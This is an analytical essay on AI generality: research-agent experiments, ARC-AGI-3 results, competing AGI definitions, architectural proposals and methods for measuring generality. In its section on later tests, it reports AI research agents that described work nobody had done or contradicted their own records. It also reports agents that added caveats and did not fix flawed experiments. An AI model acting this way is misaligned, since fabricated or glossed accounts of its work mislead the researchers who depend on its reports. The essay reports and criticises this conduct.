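Much of what people do cannot be checked automatically the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see "a growing chasm" between its performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones.

They point to an experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used the questions behind two unpublished papers so that an agent could not look up the answers. One question was about controlling a chatbot's personality, and the other was about detecting when the tables of data given to a model no longer resemble those it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and hardware for experiments. The people who wrote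 the unpublished papers then graded the agent's papers on a six-point scale, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering without help, apart from one software bug that the researchers fixed. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, although 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck in a loop of errors. Their judgement was much worse. The agent working on personality planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few warning signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed, which Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called "a huge leap". The agents' own reviewing program rejected every draft, and they responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

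An expert cited in 虎嗅's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a Nature news story, thought a harness with stricter controls could solve some of these problems. Kirgis and colleagues had repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, and nearly all the same faults appeared. Still, the sample of two questions was small, the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and companies have since released stronger models.

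Later tests found similar weaknesses. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) tested nine agents, each of which wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers. None of the 135 follow-ups met all the conditions the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work nobody had done or contradicted their own records. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as one people had recently devised. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement.

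There is also evidence that today's learned systems are general. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's store. It needed one avoidable intervention, because it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly did not choose better questions.

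A gap therefore seems real, but there is little evidence that it is growing. Showing growth would require repeating the same tests over time, and Kirgis and colleagues' main experiment was a first measurement. Hall and Myers mention an analysis that suggests otherwise. It estimates that AI's ability to direct its own experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts.

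If the gap lasts, learned systems have a kind of domain too. A language model may be strongest at tasks whose results a computer can check, whatever the subject, whereas MYCIN's domain was a single subject. Training probably contributes to this, because a company can automatically reward a model for each correct proof but needs a person to judge each research plan. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable automatic judge of research could bring quick progress, so the domain could grow without anyone writing new rules for each subject.

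### Where the abstractions come from

Unlike the builders of a symbolic program, a language model's builders do not choose one by one which features of a problem to represent. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains that the model receives each word as a list of numbers, which its layers repeatedly transform. Training adjusts the numbers, so "light bulb" is no longer a token whose only content is the links that someone wrote.

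People wrote the training text, which is full of abstractions such as "credit risk" and "prime number", and companies choose the tasks that models practice on. A model that uses these abstractions well has learned them from people, as a student does, but using them well does not show that it can form new ones.

Astra's play in ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence, because the games were unfamiliar. It invented its own notation and, when its harness let it run code, wrote software for each game. In one maze game described by ARC Prize, which had guards and moving patrols, Astra began with a program for finding routes and added rules for combat. It then wrote a model of the patrols and another program that compared its predictions with what happened. Soar's builders had said that their system could not create new representations, but Astra, a learned system, created several during this one game.

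In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), who has campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, calls this "extraordinarily vindicating" and says the key question is how robust the ability is. 虎嗅 reports that Astra discards the notation after use and cannot build on it in later tasks, which is an important limit. Soar, by contrast, kept the rules it learned.

The research agents also struggled to reconsider a problem. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. A player can discover the hidden rules of Astra's games by acting, but a failed research project may require asking a different question. Learned systems can form useful abstractions in such games, but it is uncertain how well they do so elsewhere.

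### Judging what matters

Fodor and Dreyfus doubted that a program could pick out the few relevant facts from all the facts it stored. The prompt and the numbers set by training both influence each word a language model produces, and the model doesn't search a list of assertions to find what is relevant. Current chatbots can work out that "it" means the dog in "Mary saw the dog in the window and wanted it", but the window if the sentence ends "and pressed her nose against it". Training a model on more text does not by itself make it slower, whereas adding facts slowed Cyc.

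Long projects are harder. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the AI reviews contained many of the objections that the human experts considered most serious, such as hand-picked test cases. But the agents misjudged how much these objections mattered, listing them beside numerous small complaints and giving them all similar weight. Nguyen found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important" in the paper he reviewed.

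虎嗅 describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The shop fell behind on its rent, the AI approved time off too freely, and the business lost $62,000 in its first four months. One shop is weak evidence about AI in general, but an ordinary shopkeeper has to make such judgements about rent and time off. Learned systems have overcome much of the relevance problem for a sentence or a short question, but not reliably for a job that lasts days or months.

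### One model under rival definitions

When OpenAI released Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). A few days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

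According to 虎嗅, a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally announcing AGI. He replied that the term no longer mattered to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept. 吴 notes that "the AGI era" leaves more room for interpretation than "Astra is AGI", which people can test by asking which definition it meets. 吴 also reports that Huang said in March, before Astra existed, that he thought AGI had been achieved. Such announcements may be true even though Nvidia and OpenAI both benefit from them.

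ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. Its games cover only part of what people can learn, so it declined to call Astra AGI.

AGI Society compares Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over several decades, none of which, it says, is generally accepted. For two of the oldest, Alan Turing's Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test, it cites evidence from earlier GPT models instead of results for Astra. The Imitation Game requires a machine to converse like a person, and the Lovelace Test requires it to create something that its designers cannot explain from how they designed it.

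The comparison also includes tests of physical ability, employment and scientific discovery. The Coffee Test asks a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar home, which Astra could not attempt without a robot. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage contributed another set, of ten very different tasks, and would regard success on eight as strong evidence of generality. When Astra came out, Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded on any of them.

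Astra's standing under OpenAI's charter, which is about economically valuable work, is unclear. An October 2026 article by EconoTimes reports that OpenAI published no Astra result on GDPval, its own benchmark of tasks from paid occupations. The same model therefore has a different status under each standard:

| Standard | Astra's status |
|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas: open-ended use of language | Meets it, as earlier models did |
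| ARC Prize: learning any human skill as efficiently as people | Strong evidence from one kind of game |
| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | No GDPval result |
| Imitation Game and Lovelace Test | Evidence only from earlier GPT models |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | No known success at its release |

### The argument in Nature

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in Nature, seven months before Astra, that general intelligence was already here. According to Daily Nous, they reasoned that we infer other people's intelligence from what they do and say, without looking inside their heads, and should treat machines the same way. They also argued that current models solve problems about as well as human experts, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

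The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments that a large enough table of stored answers could produce the same behaviour without being intelligent. He argued that we infer intelligence from a person's behaviour partly because we know that the person has a brain like ours. He compared this to recognizing fruit in a shop, where a quick look is enough unless we know that people have been making convincing imitations. Maudlin is right that behaviour alone does not logically establish intelligence, but stored answers are a poor explanation of the Riemann proof because nobody had that proof to store. His argument leaves open whether Claude's way of finding the proof was similar enough to a person's.

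Daniel Story found an inconsistency in how Chen and colleagues define general intelligence. They first describe it as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", then say that requiring a body is biased towards humans. If controlling a body is a cognitive task, their first description seems to include it. They defend leaving out the body by pointing out that people would consider a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio. Story accepts that the alien might be intelligent, but denies that this would make its intelligence general in the sense they first described.

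Will Conner thinks that general intelligence may require a system to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them. Chen and colleagues compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they argue could be intelligent even if it only answered questions. Neither argument settles whether general intelligence requires goals, because people who disagree about that will also disagree about whether the oracle is intelligent.

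Elisa Freschi objected to their treatment of learning. They argue that a chess master who needed ten years to learn is as good a player as one who needed a single year. The two do play equally well, but Chollet would say that the faster learner had shown more intelligence. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher, similarly complains in Musser's article that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet.

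### Facts and words

People disagree about what a word means if they would still disagree after accepting all the same results. Agüera y Arcas and Bach can agree on how much text a model was trained on and what it can do, but only Bach requires it to learn from less text before calling it general. Someone who requires a body or independent goals could accept every benchmark score in AGI Society's comparison and still refuse to call Astra general. People with different definitions would keep arguing however capable a model became, so the continuing dispute does not show that AGI has yet to arrive, contrary to what 虎嗅 argues.

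Other disagreements are about facts. Marcus predicts that Astra will have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers warn that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimization. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it works faster than he does but lacks a creative spark. The most easily tested prediction comes from Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, who told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

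## What a project should build and measure

Yudkowsky and Minsky both criticized symbolic AI and described what they would build in its place. Both thought AI researchers had wrongly imitated physics by looking for one simple principle behind intelligence, and both proposed machines with many different parts. Today's language models are closer to a design based on one principle.

### Many parts that need each other

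Yudkowsky compares the parts of a mind to organs. A heart does not catch prey, but it supplies oxygen to the organs that do, and an animal without one is dead rather than slow. In the same way, he argues, a mind consists of subsystems that do internal jobs for one another, so a design that leaves one out may not work at all. He describes five levels, each built on the one before:

- **Code** is what programmers write directly. Its counterpart in people is the brain's neurons.
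- **Sensory modalities** are systems such as vision, which detects edges, shading and motion. They can also work in reverse to produce mental images.
- **Concepts** are patterns, such as "red" or "butterfly", that the system learns from experience and stores for reuse.
- **Thoughts** are temporary combinations of concepts, much like sentences.
- **Deliberation** is a sequence of thoughts that explains, predicts, plans or designs something.

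Roughly, programmers build the modalities, the system learns the concepts, and it forms thoughts as it needs them. In Yudkowsky's view, the builders of expert systems confused these levels by writing in knowledge that the programs should have learned. A program given a finished concept of "butterfly" lacks the memories and associations it would have gained by learning the concept, and may be unable to revise it.

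His triangular light bulb illustrates how the levels would work together. "Triangular" and "light bulb" are concepts, and combining them is a thought. The mind first has to select the triangle's shape and ignore its colour and the thickness of its lines. The visual system then turns the flat shape into a solid one and smooths the edges, because the concept of a light bulb includes the knowledge that bulbs are made of glass.

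Minsky points out that even a simple sentence calls up many kinds of knowledge. Someone who hears "Mary gave Jack the book" may picture the scene, sense the movement of handing something over, recall how giving usually goes, and guess at Mary's motives. Minsky thinks the brain keeps these representations in separate "agencies", so that when one gets stuck another can carry on. Other agencies manage these specialized agencies, relying on summaries because they cannot follow every detail of the work. If two rules conflict, a managing agency might set both aside and turn to an agency that stores what worked in similar cases.

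Minsky wanted neural networks to supply flexible recognition and symbolic systems to supply search and planning. He expected designers to assemble minds from libraries of ready-made learning parts, and to spend most of their effort deciding how to connect them.

### What large networks learned without the parts

Developers train a language model's single large network to predict text, then usually train it further with rewards. They don't build separate agencies for grammar or chemistry.

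An earlier program showed how much a simpler design could achieve. DeepMind's AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves in the board game Go and another to judge positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, combined the two and learned without any human games. MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) reports that it surpassed people after three days of playing against itself and became the strongest version yet. Yudkowsky, its author, had long debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and many specialized components. Yudkowsky concluded that "reality held a more extreme position than I did". However, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and AlphaGo Zero still combined its network with a separate procedure for searching ahead.

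Language was a harder test. In a conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky accepted that GPT-3 was some evidence that larger models would keep improving. He did not think it was enough to show that a version with 300 trillion parameters, trained on ten trillion samples, would match people.

The success of language models counts against several of Minsky's predictions. He thought that neural networks generally couldn't work out the nested structure of sentences, and that giving a trained network a new task would usually require changing all its weights. Language models routinely handle nested sentences, and a user can give them a new task by changing the prompt.

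His point about memory has held up better. He argued that a uniform network could not work on a subproblem without somewhere to store its unfinished work. Reasoning models store theirs by writing out intermediate steps. GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when its harness preserved this reasoning between moves.

Minsky also predicted that uniform networks would eventually fail on larger problems, but he acknowledged that the limit might be too far off to matter. Nobody has refuted that prediction, partly because he did not specify a size.

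Current models learn to process pictures and sound from data, contrary to Yudkowsky's expectation that programmers would specify the senses directly. His claim that a system should learn its concepts has held up well. The claim that intelligence needs many interdependent parts is harder to judge, because training might produce those parts inside one network.

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of this. It compares the reasoning written on 8,262 problems by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. After adjusting for length, R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than V3's to contain questions followed by answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a switch in perspective. On a chemistry problem, R1's reasoning included an objection to its earlier assumption about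 which molecule was involved, while V3's continued to a wrong answer without one.

The researchers then trained smaller models, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. The models' outputs began to include self-questioning and shifts in perspective, although the training rewarded neither. Models first trained on examples of dialogue improved faster, especially early on.

Kim and colleagues compare this with Minsky's society of agents, but the resemblance is loose because the voices are passages of text from one network, not specialists with their own ways of representing a problem. *DialogueReason* (2025) follows Minsky more deliberately and describes building separate characters for reflection, analogies and counterexamples into a model's reasoning. Kim and colleagues' result suggests that such structure can shorten training, even if a model could have developed something similar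 without it.

A builder has good reason to start with one general learner and add parts where tests show a weakness. Memory is an obvious first part to add.

### A model of the world

Another candidate for a separate part is a world model for predicting the results of actions, which Goldfeder and colleagues also recommend. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term now covers many things, including video generators and learned simulators. A world model doesn't have to reproduce everything. A robot that stacks boxes needs to predict whether a box will fall, but it can usually ignore the picture printed on the side.

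The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model of the world, because a machine can keep checking the world itself. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can't do without such a model if it succeeds at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals. Its choices must contain information about how its world works, even if nobody built in a world model.

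The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a button works some of the time. One goal is for it to work at most *k* times in the next *n* presses, and the other is for it to work more than *k* times. The agent's first move commits it to one goal, and a competent agent will choose the more likely one. An observer can raise *k* until the choice changes, then use that value to estimate the success rate implied by the agent's choices.

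If the true probability is *P*, the estimate is wrong by at most:

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here *n* is the greatest number of steps in the agent's goals, and δ is how far the agent may fall short of the best possible success rate. For a button that works half the time and an agent that achieves half the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and at most 0.05 if it can handle 401. An agent that can pursue long goals must therefore have accurate information about its world, even if it is fairly unreliable.

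The theorem assumes a world with fixed rules and a finite number of states, all of which the agent can see and reach. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these conditions, although the estimates are worse for agents that act partly at random. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model.

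The theorem does not require a project to build the model as a separate part. A huge table of good moves would also satisfy it, because the table would contain the information. Engineers can inspect a separate model and use it for planning, but the agent's plans will be only as good as the model, and real environments are often very hard to model accurately.

Learned systems can also write world models as ordinary programs, as Astra did in the maze game. This example and the proof that Claude wrote in Lean suggest that much of the work of joining learned and symbolic parts may be giving a learned system good tools for writing and checking programs. Checking works best where someone can state exactly what counts as correct.

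### Is there a threshold?

Some researchers think a mind becomes general when it can form an abstraction for anything it encounters and use it to plan. They think this ability matters more than the arrangement of parts, and that a system either has it or lacks it. They compare generality to Turing completeness. A computer that meets a fairly low standard can run any program, given enough memory and time, while one that falls short cannot run some programs at all. A system below the threshold for generality may have an enormous stock of procedures, but it can only substitute new terms into them, as an equation solver accepts a new name for *x*.

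Supporters point to how much more humans can learn than other primates, a difference Yudkowsky also emphasizes. But the comparison with computers is weak, because ordinary computers have been Turing complete for decades without becoming intelligent, and some extremely simple systems are Turing complete too.

The difference between humans and other primates could also have come from gradual improvement. Suppose a group starts with ten ideas, and each idea leads on average to *r* further ideas. If *r* is below 1, the total is 10 / (1 − *r*), which is 20 ideas when *r* is 0.5, 100 when it is 0.9, and 1,000 when it is 0.99. When *r* reaches 1, the total grows without limit. A small, steady improvement in *r* could therefore look like a sudden jump.

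Astra's results don't fit a strict threshold well. Astra invents abstractions for unfamiliar games but does not keep them for later tasks, so it seems to have part of the ability. The argument is still useful for choosing tests, because if forming new abstractions is what matters, scores on familiar kinds of task could rise for years without showing much about that ability.

### What a passed test reveals

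Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that a test score cannot show whether a system used a general method. A general system would pass the test, but so might a system built for that test. Concluding from a pass that the method was general is therefore the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

One of his examples concerns Bongard problems, which show two sets of six drawings. The solver has to describe a feature that all the drawings in the first set have and those in the second lack. In 2018 the researcher Kharagorgiev got a neural network to do a passable job on a simplified version, in which a person had turned the open question into a choice between two answers. The network received five drawings from each set and chose which of the two remaining drawings belonged with the first set. Kharagorgiev had already trained it on a million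 images made from 24 basic drawing units.

Roitblat also discusses a study that compared doctors with a language model working alone. The researchers spent considerable time refining the model's prompt, while the doctors who used the model wrote theirs in a few minutes. Part of the model's advantage may therefore have come from the people who wrote its prompt. Roitblat lists 17 things that people supply to such models, including the training data, the network design and the choice of problems, and one that the machine contributes, the adjustment of its parameters. He compares crediting the machine with the whole result to crediting someone with running a marathon after they drove almost all of it and walked across the finish line.

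That accounting is too harsh, because adjusting billions of numbers can produce abilities that nobody knew how to write down. Roitblat also predicted that such models could not solve problems requiring insight unless somebody had already published the answer, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has refuted that.

Passing a test does not prove which method a system used, but it can be strong evidence. Suppose a general method and a test-specific one would each pass a familiar test 90 percent of the time. A pass would then not help testers tell which method the system used. On a domain nobody prepared for, the general method might pass 60 percent of the time and the test-specific one 3 percent. A pass there makes the odds in favour of the general method 20 times higher. Testers should therefore look for tasks on which a specially prepared system would probably fail.

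### Measuring how far a system reaches

The complaints about symbolic AI can be turned into a procedure for measuring generality:

1. **Choose unforeseen domains.** Outsiders pick them after the developers have stopped changing the system.
2. **Record what people supplied.** The record covers relevant training tasks, instructions, tools and the harness.
3. **Widen the domain in steps.** Testers note where success begins to fall.
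4. **Count the cost of each new domain.** This includes human work as well as examples and computing.
5. **Test for new abstractions.** Testers check whether the system can reuse an idea it formed by itself.

In the hypothetical example below, outsiders give various jobs to a system built to plan supermarket deliveries. The figures are illustrative. The third column shows the human work needed to bring the system up to 90 percent, and the fourth shows the work needed to build a specialist program that does equally well.

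| Domain | Success without extra help | Work to adapt the system | Work to build a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket deliveries | 96% | None | – |
| Deliveries when floods close roads | 93% | None | – |
| Hospital supplies that can spoil | 78% | 20 hours | 400 hours |
| School timetables | 45% | 120 hours | 300 hours |
| Sharing out supplies after an earthquake | 20% | 450 hours | 500 hours |

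The average success rate of 66 percent doesn't show how much the work of adapting the system varies between tasks. Adapting it to hospital deliveries takes 5 percent of the work that a specialist would need. The figure is 40 percent for timetables and 90 percent for the earthquake, where people would do almost as much work as if they had started again. The system is general across deliveries and somewhat useful for other planning.

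The testers then measure what the harness contributes. With a basic harness, the system succeeds at 50 percent of the hospital tasks. Restoring its memory raises this to 70 percent, and restoring a route planner that the developers wrote raises it to 78 percent. A general-purpose memory adds no knowledge of hospitals or roads, but the route planner contains knowledge that people supplied. Reporting the two gains separately lets readers decide how much credit to give the system.

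For the last step, suppose the system has noted from its hospital work that a late delivery may be worthless. Testers give three copies of the system the same 100 tasks about pouring concrete, which sets if left too long. The first copy keeps its notes and succeeds 70 times. The second starts without them and succeeds 52 times, a gap unlikely to arise by chance. The third gets equally long notes about an unrelated job, to check whether any notes would help. If it does no better than the second, the system has probably carried over something useful from hospitals to concrete.

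Unlike a fixed benchmark, this procedure requires testers to keep finding new domains, because developers can prepare for a domain once it is published. The hours also depend on who does the work. Language models' training data covers nearly every occupation, so outsiders may have to invent rules rather than find a subject that is new to the model. Measuring how much effort adaptation takes is close to what supporters of Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence want, but this procedure also counts the help that people give.

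### Generality in place of intelligence

*On the Measure of a Model*, by Ruchira Dhar, Ninell Oldenburg and Anders Søgaard, proposes that evaluators stop trying to measure intelligence. The three researchers found that models' scores on ARC did not closely match their standing on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. They think evaluators can explain and predict performance without assuming that it comes from a single property called intelligence.

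They illustrate this with three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One assumes that handball and badminton are the only games worth testing, and her robot fails at polo. Another looks for a single "athletic intelligence", but no such quality meets the games' conflicting demands. The third optimizes for performance across all three games and succeeds. The comparison is unfair to the first engineer, because the third knew that polo would be included.

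One definition of generality is a model's expected score on tasks drawn from a chosen distribution. Testing the model on more tasks makes the estimate of that score more precise. If the tasks are independent, the error shrinks with the square root of their number, so 100 tasks give an estimate five times as precise as four. But the estimate applies only to the chosen distribution, and a different distribution can reverse the ranking of two models.

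Dhar and colleagues introduce a second measure, based on how success changes with difficulty. They divide 1 by the spread of a model's successes across the range of difficulty. They call this a direct measure of generality too, although it can contradict the first. In the examples below, difficulty runs from 0 to 4 and tasks are distributed evenly across that range.

| What the system solves | Average score | 1 ÷ spread |
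|---|---|---|
| Every task | 100% | 0.43 |
| Every task up to difficulty 2, none above | 50% | 1.22 |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 50% | 0.61 |
| A tenth of the tasks at every difficulty | 10% | 1.37 |

By the second measure, the system that solves everything is the least general, and the one that solves only a tenth of the tasks is the most general. The measure makes more sense for comparing the two middle systems, which have the same average. One reliably solves the easier half of the tasks, while the other solves some and fails others at every level of difficulty, as a specialist might. Evaluators should therefore report both numbers and compare spreads only between systems with similar averages.

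### Judging the definitions

A project still has to choose which definition its tests will serve. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by J. E. Aguilera Briones, offers a way to compare the candidates. It asks whether people could use a definition to settle a public dispute about a particular system, and rates each on five criteria:

- **Testability:** could competent people agree on the result of a test?
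- **Breadth:** does the definition require success across different domains, which nobody can change after seeing the results?
- **Autonomy:** does it state whether a system must set its own goals?
- **Standard:** does it specify whom or what the system has to match?
- **Stability:** can people still interpret old results after a revision?

| Definition | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
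|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at a chosen set of tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Morris and colleagues | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Aguilera Briones does not add up the ratings, because a total would hide the differences between them. The framework also includes an audit of who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who decides whether a system meets the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal that decision, and who may change the rule.

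The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft shows why this matters, because the companies have twice changed who could apply the definition of AGI or how much depended on it. Public accounts suggest that the 2019 terms let OpenAI make the initial decision about whether it had achieved AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel would verify any declaration of AGI, which would affect Microsoft's exclusive rights. In April 2026 they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones.

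The main objection to the framework is that one person chose the criteria, selected the definitions and gave all the ratings. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and discloses a professional interest in the framework's success. Others can use the published rules to challenge the ratings, but nobody has yet shown that independent raters would give similar ones. A high rating also does not show that a definition measures something worth building. For example, a precise test of how well machines solve coloured puzzles could rate highly on testability and still have little to do with a project's purpose.

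The audit is useful even to people who reject the five ratings. If the developers of the delivery system chose the unfamiliar domains and ran the tests themselves, they could report accurate figures and still give a misleading impression of how general the system was. Outsiders need to choose the domains and see the record of what the developers supplied.
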